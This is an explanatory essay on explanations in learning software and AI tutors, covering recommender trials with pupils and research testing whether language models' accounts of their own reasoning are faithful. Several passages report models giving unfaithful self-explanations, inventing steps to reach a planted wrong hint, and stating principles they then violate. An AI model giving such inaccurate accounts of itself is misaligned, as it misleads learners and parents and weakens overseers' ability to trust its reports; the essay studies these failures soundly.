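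The students with the automatic page said they had a better general understanding of why they got hints. They also made 70% of the possible improvement between the tests, compared with 20% for the control group. This difference of 2.9 standard deviations is very large for an extra half-minute per hint spent reading explanations. Some of it may be due to an unusually weak control group, which did much worse than either group in the 2019 study.

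Bahel and colleagues also found that students who looked at the explanations for longer learned more, with a correlation of 0.5. But they calculated this across both groups, and one group was higher on both measures, so the correlation could be positive even if viewing time made no difference within either group. The two control students who spent longest on the later pages learned very little. The study is good evidence that opening a page automatically gets people to look at it, but a larger trial is needed to test the effect on learning.

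Opening explanations automatically also goes against what many students say they want. *Integrating Explanations in Active Video Watching* (Lumapas, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 103 university students about a platform where students comment on teaching videos and an AI system labels the quality of each comment. Sixty-six wanted explanations on demand, and 37 wanted one every time. In a pilot of an on-demand version, 47 of the 50 students who commented opened an explanation. Explanations for weaker comments included a suggestion and an example of a better comment, which may be why so many students opened them. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved the students' comments.

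### A real reason, an empty reason and no reason

The studies with adolescents mostly come from one research group in Belgium and concern the choice of exercises, not hints. *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert, 2022) reports a trial with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 who used Wiski, a website of multiple-choice maths exercises.

Wiski gave every pupil and every exercise a rating. It found the seven exercises rated closest to 50 points above the pupil, used the results of similar pupils to predict how many attempts each would take, and recommended the three with the lowest predictions. The researchers randomly divided the pupils into three groups. Twelve saw a real explanation: a statement that the exercise matched their level, a prediction of how many attempts they would need, and a bar chart of how many their peers had needed. Another twelve saw a placebo: "Exercise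 X is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated." The remaining 13 saw only that Wiski recommended the exercise.

Even the real explanation was slightly simplified. Pupils were told that the exercises matched their level, although the rule was designed to select slightly harder ones. Most pupils would probably accept that as close enough, but "a little harder than your level" would have been more accurate and just as short.

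After five exercises, the pupils with real explanations rated Wiski as more competent and more transparent than the other two groups did. They also scored higher on an overall measure of trust built from many questions, but not significantly higher on the one direct question about whether they trusted Wiski to recommend exercises. One pupil said they "didn't really read the explanation."

The placebo made no significant difference compared with no explanation, and in this sample the pupils who received it gave Wiski the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. This is encouraging because younger children accepted circular answers from voice assistants in other experiments. With a dozen pupils in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest placebo effect. A placebo group is still worth including because without one, researchers cannot tell whether pupils respond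 to the reason itself or to any text in its place.

### One exercise, worked through

For the next trial, Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023), in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, used a simpler rule, the Elo system from chess. Pupils set their own starting rating with a slider running from 1000 (novice) to 2000 (expert), and teachers set the starting ratings of the exercises. If a pupil's rating is L and an exercise's is E, the predicted chance of a correct answer is:

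P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − L) / 400))

Wiski then picked the exercises for which this chance was closest to 0.7, which should make them challenging but manageable. After each answer, the pupil's rating changed by 160 × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The exercise's rating moved by the same amount in the opposite direction.

For a pupil rated 1400 and an exercise rated 1250, the exponent is −150/400, or −0.375, and 10 to that power is about 0.422, so P is 1/1.422, or about 0.70. A correct answer raises the pupil's rating by 160 × 0.297, or about 47 points, and a wrong one lowers it by 160 × 0.703, or about 113. The next exercise is set about 147 points below the pupil's rating, where the chance of a correct answer is 70%.

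| | Pupil's rating | Exercise's rating | Best rating for the next exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 1400 | 1250 | 1253 |
| After a correct answer | 1447 | 1203 | 1300 |
| After a wrong answer | 1287 | 1363 | 1140 |

A true why explanation follows directly: "You got this exercise because we estimate that you have about a 70% chance of getting it right, which is what we aim for." Saying "You got this exercise because you need more practice with denominators" would sound more like a teacher but would be false, because the formula contains nothing about denominators. Even the true explanation doesn't show that 1400 is the right rating. The rating began as the pupil's own guess, and one slip of the finger can lower it by 113 points.

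A true what-if explanation comes from the bottom two rows: "If you get this right, your next exercise will be harder. If you get it wrong, it will be easier, and your rating will drop by more than it would have risen." The larger drop follows from the odds, though it could seem unfair to a child. If the 70% estimate is right, the average gain (0.703 × 47.5) and the average loss (0.297 × 112.5) are both about 33.4 points, so they cancel out. An explanation that mentions only the 47 points is accurate for a correct answer, but it makes the pupil's prospects look better than they are.

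### A slider and a chart of its effects

The 2023 trial involved 76 pupils aged 12 to 17, of whom 71 completed the questionnaire. All of them read that Wiski would choose the two exercises that best suited their level, then solved three pairs of exercises. The pupils were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group, of 22 pupils, got no further features. Another 25 could use a slider after each pair to ask for easier or harder exercises. The remaining 24 had the slider and also saw a line chart of how their rating had changed, with a short text that separated the effect of their answers from the effect of the slider.

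This separation was useful because the slider changed the pupil's rating by up to 10%. A pupil rated 1447 who dragged it all the way to "harder" would jump to about 1592, gaining roughly three times as many points as the correct answer earned in the worked example. From then on, the rating would partly reflect the pupil's opinion. One pupil complained that they had wanted to go up one level but went up two.

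The slider alone did not significantly change trust. On the direct question, scored from 1 to 7, the average was the same with the slider as without it. With the chart, the average was 0.78 points higher than in either of the other groups. The pupils who saw the chart also felt they understood the recommendations better, scoring 1.04 points higher than the group with no slider and 0.74 points higher than the group with only the slider.

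Ooge and colleagues used one-sided tests, which detect only a change in the expected direction and make it easier to get a significant result. The overall trust score was higher with the chart than with the slider alone (p = 0.039), but this difference would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. The results for perceived understanding were much stronger and would have been significant in either test.

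The chart may also have raised trust because it showed most pupils a rising rating. Ratings rose in all three groups, by an average of 135 points among the pupils who saw the chart. These pupils rated Wiski as more benevolent, meaning that they thought it wanted them to improve, but not as significantly more competent or honest. Pupils whose ratings fell might have reacted differently. A trial could test this by showing the same chart to pupils with rising and falling ratings and comparing their trust.

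### What a trust questionnaire measures

The 2022 and 2023 trials with Wiski measured trust in two ways. One was the single statement "I trust Wiski to recommend me maths exercises." The other was an average of three scores: trusting beliefs (whether Wiski is competent, benevolent and honest), intention to use it again, and perceived transparency. The single statement is quick to answer, but pupils may understand the word "trust" differently, and the longer questionnaire makes clearer what they are agreeing to.

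The longer version has a drawback for studies of explanations because it counts feeling informed as part of trust. In 2023, the overall score was 0.55 points higher with the slider and chart than with neither. Perceived transparency, one of three equal parts of the score, rose by 1.04 and accounted for about 0.35 of those points. The other two parts rose by about 0.3 on average. Reporting perceived transparency separately from the other parts would help a designer see whether explanations lead to trust.

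The study measured transparency by pupils' responses to statements such as "I understood why the exercises were recommended to me", and did not test whether they had understood. About half the responses to a more specific statement, that Wiski explains why it recommends the exercises, were negative. The pupils may have had a general sense of how the ratings moved without feeling that they had received a reason for the recommendations.

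A higher score on either measure is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Testing whether trust is calibrated therefore requires bad recommendations as well as good ones. Researchers could give half the pupils a working recommender and the other half one that picks exercises at random, each with an honest explanation. A useful explanation would raise trust in the first and lower it in the second. Neither these trials nor the ACSP studies did anything like this, so a rise in trust could mean that learners had become better informed or just easier to persuade.

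Some pupils showed good judgement without any help. One in the 2023 trial wrote, "It's hard to say whether I fully trust it after just a few exercises." This was sensible, because the pupil had done only six exercises, from a self-chosen starting point, with swings of up to 160 points per answer. Yet this answer would score lower on a trust questionnaire than blind enthusiasm.

### Why charts and what-if charts

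Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, spent less time on ratings and more on watching people use explanations. They ran four small studies. The first was a discussion with 3 teachers and 6 people from educational technology companies. In the second, 6 pupils thought aloud while using a prototype. The third consisted of focus groups with 7 teachers and education specialists, and the fourth of sessions with 6 more pupils.

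The prototype for the first group of pupils, in 8th to 11th grade, had two charts beside the recommended exercises. The "why" chart showed each topic as a branch and each exercise as a dot on it, placed by difficulty. The recommended exercises lay close to a label marking the pupil's level. The "what-if" chart showed how far the label would move if the pupil solved the exercises correctly.

All six pupils found the dots unclear at first, and many did not read the explanatory text until the researchers asked them to. One said there was too much text. The pupils also tended not to connect the charts with the exercises next to them. But five of the six understood that the recommendations depended on their earlier results and level.

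The sixth, whom the paper calls A1, thought the dots were other pupils and concluded that the system chose exercises by comparing pupils with one another. This was a reasonable guess, and the 2022 version of Wiski had worked partly in that way, but it was wrong about this prototype. The chart was accurate, but A1 misread it despite being the only pupil who said that understanding a recommendation would make them keener to do the exercise.

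The teachers and specialists doubted that pupils needed the why chart. "Students just want to know which exercises they should solve," one said. Another thought pupils should know why an exercise was worth doing, which is different from why the system had picked it. They preferred the what-if chart for pupils and thought the why chart was more useful to teachers, who could use it to monitor progress or to answer parents who asked why their child had been given certain exercises.

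The researchers then dropped the why chart and combined the what-if chart with a slider, so that the predicted level moved as the pupil chose easier or harder exercises. Five of the six pupils in the last study, all seventh-graders, liked this version best. It also corrected one pupil's belief that a successful set of exercises would always move them up a whole level. These pupils read slowly and were less fluent in Dutch than the earlier group. The colours and icons helped them follow the chart when they did not know words such as "proficient".

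The what-if chart showed what would happen if everything went well. As in the worked Elo example, such a prediction can be correct and still leave out how much a pupil would likely lose by making mistakes. Ooge and colleagues suggest adding the possible fall, or the change that similar pupils usually see. They also warn that promises of large progress may stop motivating pupils who never achieve it.

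Another version replaced the chart with encouragement. If a pupil picked an easy setting, the screen might show the message "I believe you can handle a harder level." The software chose messages at random from a short list for each slider position, regardless of how the pupil had been doing. One pupil said the message persuaded them to choose harder exercises. Another objected that it should not push harder work after mistakes. Like "I could see you were nearly there" in the fractions case, these messages suggest a judgement about the pupil that the software never made.

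The conclusion that "why" explanations suit teachers better than pupils is based on 6 pupils who used one complicated chart. None of the four studies compared a what-if chart with a single plain sentence giving the reason. They also dealt only with the choice of exercises, which pupils are used to leaving to others. A child who asks for an answer and gets a question back may be more eager to know why.

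### Do explanations help pupils learn?

The largest of these studies with school pupils, *Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024), followed 276 pupils aged 15 to 16 at a Japanese high school as they practised for a maths test over a short holiday. The recommender extracted the concepts in each problem from its wording, such as "set" and "positive divisor" from a problem about the set of all positive divisors of 12. The recommender used a pupil's past answers to estimate how well they knew each concept, and then how much their knowledge would grow if they solved a given problem.

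Four classes saw only the recommendations. Three classes also saw their estimated mastery of each concept, the difficulty of each problem for them, and a what-if explanation of how their mastery would change if they solved it. The classes with explanations improved more and had a better opinion of the system, although they did not solve more problems. Among pupils with weaker maths, those who viewed more recommendations improved more.

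Dai and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes, so the experiment was closer to a comparison of seven classes than of 276 individuals. One especially good teacher or hard-working class in the explanation group could have produced much the same results. The explanations also told pupils which concepts they were weak in. Pupils may have learned more because they could see what to revise, whether or not they cared why the software had picked a problem. That might be reason enough for a school to show the information, but it is not evidence that understanding the recommender helped.

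In *Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource* (2026), Chen randomly assigned 72 undergraduates learning the programming language R to work without AI, with an AI assistant that gave brief answers, or with one that explained its answers in steps. If a student asked why an average came out as "NA", R's marker for a missing value, the brief version supplied corrected code. The step-by-step version explained that the data had a gap, that R carries gaps through its calculations, and how the corrected code handled the gap.

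In preliminary results from three half-hour sessions, students who saw the steps gained more conceptual understanding than either of the other groups. They were also more engaged than the students without AI, but not significantly more than those who received brief answers. The steps explained R but not why the assistant chose its reply, just as a worked example would explain the girl's sum but not why the tutor responded as it did. Instructors checked a sample of the explanations for accuracy, but Chen did not test whether they were faithful.

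### Asking children what they want explained

Most of these researchers chose the explanation and then asked learners about it. Grawemeyer and Mavrikis (2025), in *Developing Artificial Intelligence Explanations for Technology Enhanced Learning*, instead involved children with special educational needs and their teachers in designing explanations for a maths learning environment. The children were particularly curious about how the AI had "learned" maths. Their teachers wanted to know about the algorithm, the data it used and the ethical issues.

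This was design work, so it shows what these children and teachers wanted to know, but not whether any explanation helped them. The children's question still deserves attention because most of the trials did not try to answer it. Wiski's charts don't show where its abilities came from. The closest match is the ACSP page on the origin of the system's rules, which describes how other students' data went into the system, but its intended readers already knew some computer science. A child would first need an explanation of what it means for a machine to learn from examples.

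## Tests of whether a language model's account of itself is true

Designers wrote the rules that chose each hint or exercise in the ACSP applet and Wiski, so they could explain those choices truthfully. Nobody wrote such rules for a language model's replies. If the girl in the invented case about fractions asks her tutor, "Why did you say that?", the model produces a second reply the same way it produced the first. This second reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave a response.

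To explain its earlier reply, the model can use the company's hidden instructions and its own question about the bottom numbers. Some internal information from processing that text may also carry over. But no part of the software looks up what caused the earlier reply or checks the explanation against it. "I asked because you added the bottom numbers" may well be true, but the model could have written the same sentence to explain a question in a conversation between two other people.

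### A sum done one way and explained another

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found one false self-explanation by looking inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, as it added 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, whose components often match an idea a person can name, such as "ends in 9". Then they traced which components influenced the answer.

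Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the trace of that conversation showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its internal numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer account of the same research, adds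 that the model had to develop its own methods for working "in its head".

The carrying explanation is sound as teaching. A child who follows it will get 95 and will get the next sum right too. It is false only as an answer to "How did you get that?" The difference would matter if the model made a mistake. A wrong estimate could make the answer off by ten, and a parent who believed the explanation would check whether the model had forgotten to carry the 1.

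One case shows that a self-explanation can be false, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those, they traced only a small fraction of the model's computation. But they checked some findings by altering the model. In a related task, working out the year of a journal volume, they replaced the "6 plus 9" component with one for "9 plus 9", and the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

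According to Anthropic, understanding such a trace takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words. No tutoring company could do this for every hint, so most tests look for mismatches between what the model writes about itself and what it does, without examining its internals.

### Planting a cue

One test comes from a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researcher adds a cue to a question that should not affect the model's answer but might, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is right. If the model changes its answer to match the cue and its explanation does not mention the cue, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer.

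A tutoring company could run this test by sending the girl's sum, 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6, to the tutor a hundred times and adding the line "her brother struggled with maths" to half the messages. If the tutor gave easier hints whenever the line was there, but always explained them by saying that she had added the bottom numbers, the explanation would describe her mistake correctly but leave out the reason for the easier hints.

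Anthropic reports a case in which researchers could also observe the cue's effect inside the model. They gave Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint about the answer, and it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, inventing intermediate steps that led to it. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its internal ones. Wrong hints are common in tutoring, since a pupil gives one whenever she types a wrong answer and asks whether it is right.

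Yanda Chen and colleagues used planted cues again in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a "vanishing signal problem" with this method in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*: it works only on a model that falls for the cue, and newer models do so less often. A model that ignores the line about the brother, for example, passes the test without having explained anything. The paper also quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded in 2025 that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

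### Altering the written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested such reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In tests of this kind, researchers change the written steps and see whether the answer changes too.

Suppose the tutor writes in its private notes, "She added the bottom numbers, so ask about those." A researcher changes the diagnosis to "She copied the question wrongly" and lets the model continue. If the tutor now asks the child to reread the question, the diagnosis was affecting its choice. If it still asks about the bottom numbers, the diagnosis may have had no effect.

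An unchanged answer may also mean that the model, which can still see the girl's sum, noticed the false diagnosis and ignored it without saying so, as a good teacher would. A changed answer is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the altered sentence had some effect, and the model's account may still leave out other causes. The tests themselves also need checking, and one of the projects in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a framework for assessing how reliable existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are.

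This method also can't settle the girl's question. A reason the tutor writes after its reply can't have caused that reply, so changing the reason wouldn't change the reply. The company could test the tutor's earlier private notes if it had access to them, but the girl doesn't read those notes.

### Asking what would flip the answer

Anyone can test a what-if explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (September 2026) tested such explanations on the models that produced them. A model first labelled a text, for example a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible so that its own label would change, and labelled the edited version. If the label changed, the researchers counted the explanation as faithful.

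The study covered ten models from two families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5. It used film reviews and sentence pairs, where the task was to decide how one sentence bears on the truth of the other. Larger models did much better. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and the share of successful flips rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. That rate cannot continue for long, because eight doublings would add 96 points.

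The larger models also made a higher share of their edits in the passages that people had marked as evidence for a label. A model that changed ten words, eight of them in marked passages, would score 0.8. When the researchers told models to name the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and looked more human, but they flipped the label less reliably. A tutor's designer who chose instructions by how teacher-like the explanations sounded could likewise end up with less reliable explanations.

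A successful flip is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would reverse almost any reader's opinion of a review, so a model can pass by understanding film reviews without knowing anything special about itself. Kalyvas and colleagues accept that the edits are evidence about a model's behaviour and don't give direct access to its internal reasoning.

Evidence about behaviour is still enough for the girl when she types a second wrong answer to check the tutor's two-tries rule.

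### Rewording a situation without changing it

AI tutors also make claims about their own state, such as "I'm not sure I understood you" or "I'm confident that you're ready to move on." *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) tested whether such claims stay the same when only the description of a situation changes.

He had four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. At each step, the models had to name their current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They also had a tool that was described as clearing internal "strain" and returning the system to a neutral state, but it only produced a message saying that the reset was complete.

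After a model used the tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points, although it was no closer to finishing the job. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" at 5 to "cautiously optimistic" at 3. A second tool, which had a neutral description and only reported that the system was running normally, had smaller effects, and none on Claude Opus 4.5. The average fall was about as large when the researcher kept the soothing description but made the tool's message neutral, so the description seems to have caused most of the fall. Two of the four models still showed the effect when told to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

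These results don't show that the models were misreporting, because the soothing words may have changed some internal state that the models then rated correctly. Szeider allows for this, but argues that the ratings are a poor guide to the task either way. The models were also given a deliberately false description of the tool, and a person told that a sugar pill was a painkiller might report less pain too.

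The study is about reported strain rather than reasons for an answer, so it applies only indirectly to tutoring. But it does suggest an easy check: a company could give its tutor a tool called "deep diagnosis" that returns no information about the pupil. If the tutor then became more confident that it knew why she had written 4/6, the increase would come from the tool's name.

### Predicting the next case

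Mayne and colleagues measure how much a model's explanation helps predict what the model will do next. This is a more forgiving test than looking for falsehoods in the explanation.

One of their tasks is to decide from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. The model under test gives its answer and explains it. The researchers then pick another patient from the same medical dataset who differs in no more than two details, such as age and cholesterol. A second language model, the predictor, guesses what the first will say about this new patient. It makes one guess without seeing the explanation and one after seeing it. With accuracy written as a fraction, the scores are:

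Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The same calculation would work for a tutor that must either give a hint or show the answer at each of 100 moments. A predictor that knows only what the tutor did at a similar moment might get 70 of these choices right. After reading the tutor's explanation, "I show the answer after two wrong tries", it might get 80 right, a gain of 10 percentage points. Its errors would fall from 30 to 20, so the normalised gain, which is the share of errors removed, would be 10/30, or about 33%.

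Normalising accounts for how much room the predictor had to improve. A rise from 90 to 95 correct is only 5 points, but it removes half the errors. The score is negative if the predictor does worse with the explanation than without it. If the explanation had lowered the predictor's score from 70 to 64, the normalised gain would have been −20%.

A vague explanation scores nothing, even if it is true. "I want you to learn" could explain either giving a hint or showing the answer, so it would not help anyone predict which the tutor will do.

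Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, work, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved accuracy when averaged over five predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. The largest gain was close to the tutor example and came from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%.

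Larger models did not consistently explain themselves better in Mayne and colleagues' study, where a small model came first. Explanations from the Qwen 3 family improved steadily with size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5, the top model in its family, scored 28.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%. A company that moves its tutor to a more powerful model shouldn't assume that the reasons the tutor gives will become more accurate.

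The averages also include explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up between about 6% and 15% of cases for the ten models with published figures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A tutor's explanation would be misleading in the same way if it said it always waited for two wrong tries before showing the answer, then showed another child the answer after one.

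The average normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues warn against drawing practical lessons from these differences, because the sets of cases differ in many ways at once. Nobody has measured whether the gain for a tutor's decisions, such as refusing to give a tired ten-year-old an answer, would be closer to the diabetes result or the moral dilemma result.

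An account of a model can predict its answers correctly and still be wrong about how it produces them. Someone who wrongly believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carried the 1 would still predict its answer to 36 + 59, which is 95, and its answers to most other sums. This may not matter much to the girl. If the tutor's reason lets her predict when it will show her the answer, she knows something useful about the tutor, even if the reason doesn't describe its internal process.

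It is less clear that a child would benefit as much as the predictors did, since they were all language models. The explanations helped the weaker models more, with the least accurate gaining 11.9 points and the most accurate 4.8. A child might have even more to gain, but she would first have to understand the explanation.

### Checking "I saw what you were missing"

An AI tutor might justify a hint by saying, "I saw what you were missing." This implies that it worked out what the pupil didn't know and chose the hint to fill that gap. Working out what someone else knows or wants is called mentalising. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to examine claims like the tutor's without asking a model for its reasons.

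The task used a network of points joined by one-way routes, with a reward at each point. A simulated learner knew only some of the routes and took the best path it knew from top to bottom. The model acting as teacher saw the whole network and the learner's path, and could reveal one route.

A teacher who mentalises would use the path to infer which routes the learner probably doesn't know. A lazier one would reveal a route between two high-scoring points. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the learner doesn't know route A, in which case revealing it would add 5 points, and a 20% chance that the learner doesn't know route B, in which case revealing it would add 10. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points for revealing A and 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for revealing B, so the teacher who mentalises reveals A. If B joins the higher-scoring points, the lazier teacher reveals B, even though the learner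 probably knows it already.

The researchers gave each model 40 of these choices, repeated the exercise many times, and calculated which teaching rule best fitted the results. For most models, the best fit was working out what the learner is missing and choosing accordingly. Results for people were more mixed, with some relying on shortcuts. Results were also mixed for a few models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. So "I saw what you were missing" may be a fair description of how some models choose, at least on this task.

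A second experiment makes the sentence harder to trust. Before teaching, some models had to pick three routes that the learner probably didn't know. They picked sensibly, but this step did not reliably improve their later teaching and sometimes made it worse, although it had helped people in an earlier study. A model can therefore identify a learner's gaps quite well without using that knowledge to teach better. If a tutor correctly tells the girl that she hasn't understood common denominators, that doesn't show it chose the hint for that reason.

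The fitted rule describes the pattern of choices, but a different process inside the model could produce the same pattern. Harootonian and colleagues also didn't compare the models' choices with any reasons the models gave. A good test would be to collect the hints that came with "I saw what you were missing" and check whether the mentalising rule fits those hints better than it fits the others.

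### The case against the tests

In their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues distrust both self-explanations and most methods for testing them. The paper contains no experiments, but other people's results bear on each of its arguments.

Their first argument is that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so it cannot explain itself by looking inward. Mayne and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If self-explanations were only plausible guesses, the other model's explanation should have helped just as much. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The advantage held for the Gemma 3 models, which do no private reasoning beforehand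 and so could not have copied their explanations from it.

This is evidence of a little self-knowledge. Self-explanations scored between 30.2% and 35.9% across the families, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for outsiders' explanations. Outside models provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit without access to the internals of the model they were explaining. Herrewijnen and colleagues are probably wrong that models have no access to their own internals, but right that most of a self-explanation comes from elsewhere. An outsider's explanation can still be correct, since models that learned from similar text may weigh a patient's age in similar ways.

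They also argue that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself. This is a problem when a model has to answer and explain together. Mayne and colleagues randomized the order of the two, which spreads the problem out but doesn't remove it. The problem doesn't arise when a child asks why the tutor gave a reply that is already on her screen, though her question could influence what the tutor does next.

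Their remaining objection to self-explanations is that models flatter people and make things up. The soothing tool and the false principle about the car both support this objection. Both examples are good reasons to doubt any particular explanation, but they don't overturn the finding that explanations are informative on average.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the tests because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this inconsistency by having two models answer every question repeatedly. A perfect predictor could have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other, while the actual scores were about 35%. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall. It also makes a model harder to predict, so it is more likely to hide a gain than to produce one.

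The objection about wording is stronger. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a change after a planted cue may not be caused by the cue's content. A cue test needs a neutral extra line for comparison, just as Szeider needed a neutral tool. Mayne and colleagues tried three wordings of their questions and found no significant difference in the scores, but they compared wordings with only one model, on three of their seven sets of cases.

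Herrewijnen and colleagues also worry about artificial text, because deleting words can leave a passage that no one would write, and model-generated text may contain patterns that the model picks up on. This could affect the film review experiment, since the same model wrote and judged the edits. It doesn't affect the main predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study, which used cases from existing datasets.

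In a footnote, Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude simulatability from their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they never directly address the best opposing evidence. They prefer to judge explanations by "actionability", meaning whether they help people make good decisions. This standard is attractive for parents, but Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A parent who accepts this still needs a way to tell which explanations are faithful.

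The positive findings still hold for averages despite most of these objections. They are less useful to the father, who has a single sentence to judge and cannot tell whether it is one of the informative explanations or one of the 6% or more that would mislead everyone.

### From patients and film reviews to tutoring

None of these tests used tutoring dialogues. The study of teaching choices came closest, but its pupils were software and never asked for an explanation. The results may not apply to AI tutors, partly because the company behind a tutor may have told it not to reveal its instructions. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they say it is an open question how faithfulness in that setting relates to faithfulness when a model might hide its reasoning.

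Tutoring is easier to test in one way. When a written instruction causes a reply, the company can delete the instruction and run the lesson again. If the tutor says it must wait for two wrong tries but waits just as often without the rule, the rule was not the reason.

Mayne and colleagues' scores currently suit questions with a fixed choice of answers, and extending them to free writing is an unsolved problem. A company could not yet use them to judge an explanation of why its tutor wrote "bottom numbers" instead of "denominators". But giving a hint or showing the answer is a choice between two options, so a company with saved lessons could already run the test on that choice. It could also ask ten-year-olds and their parents to make the predictions, which would show whether the tutor's reasons were informative and whether the people who asked for them had understood them.

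## Tutors built so that the stated reason is the real one

A company that wants its tutor to give true reasons has alternatives to relying on a language model's account of itself. It can let fixed rules make the decisions, have the model set out a diagnosis before it replies, train the model to explain itself better, or show which lesson page the tutor used. Engineers have tried the first three, testing the software on prepared problems or simulated pupils. Such tests can show that a design works as described, but not that a ten-year-old would understand the explanations or learn more from the tutor.

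### Rules choose the move and a model words it

*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) describes ES-LLMs, a maths tutor that chooses its tutoring move separately from the wording. The name is short for "Ensemble of Specialized LLMs" (large language models), but the specialists are mostly sets of fixed rules, and the tutor calls a language model only once per turn.

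After each answer, the tutor updates its estimate of whether the pupil has mastered the skill. Several components then propose moves. One suggests a small, medium or full hint, another suggests encouragement, and another suggests moving on to the next problem once estimated mastery passes 95%. A program called the orchestrator ranks the proposals, with safety rules first, then assessment, feedback, hints and motivation. If a pupil asks for a hint before trying the problem, a safety rule blocks the hint, even if the hint component proposed one. The orchestrator sends its decisions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to turn them into one short reply without changing them.

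Suppose the girl's fractions tutor worked this way and kept its rule about two wrong tries. ES-LLMs estimates mastery with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which allows for pupils who know a skill but slip, and for pupils who don't know it but guess correctly. Say the tutor starts with a 40% chance that she can add fractions, and assumes a 10% chance of a slip, a 20% chance of a lucky guess and a 10% chance of learning the skill from each try. When she types 4/6, the calculation is:

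Chance that she knew the skill = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.077

Chance after allowing for learning = 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17

The tutor would store the result in a decision record, which holds the rule, diagnosis or data behind its move. For this turn, it might look like this:

| Entry | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Pupil's answer | 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6, incorrect |
| Wrong tries on this sum | 1 |
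| Estimated mastery | 40% before, 17% after |
| Diagnosis | Does not use a common denominator |
| Moves proposed | Small hint; show the answer |
| Rule applied | Do not show the answer before two wrong tries |
| Move chosen | Small hint |
| Reply | "What do you notice about the bottom numbers?" |

This example adds the diagnosis. The rules Kadir describes rely mainly on correct answers, estimated mastery, and the number of tries and hints.

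When the girl asks why she didn't get the answer, the software can fill in a ready-made sentence from the record: "I can show you the answer after two wrong tries, and you have had one." This explanation is faithful because it gives the rule and the count that blocked the answer. ES-LLMs already uses ready-made wording for its replies when the language model is unavailable, and a company could use the same method for every explanation.

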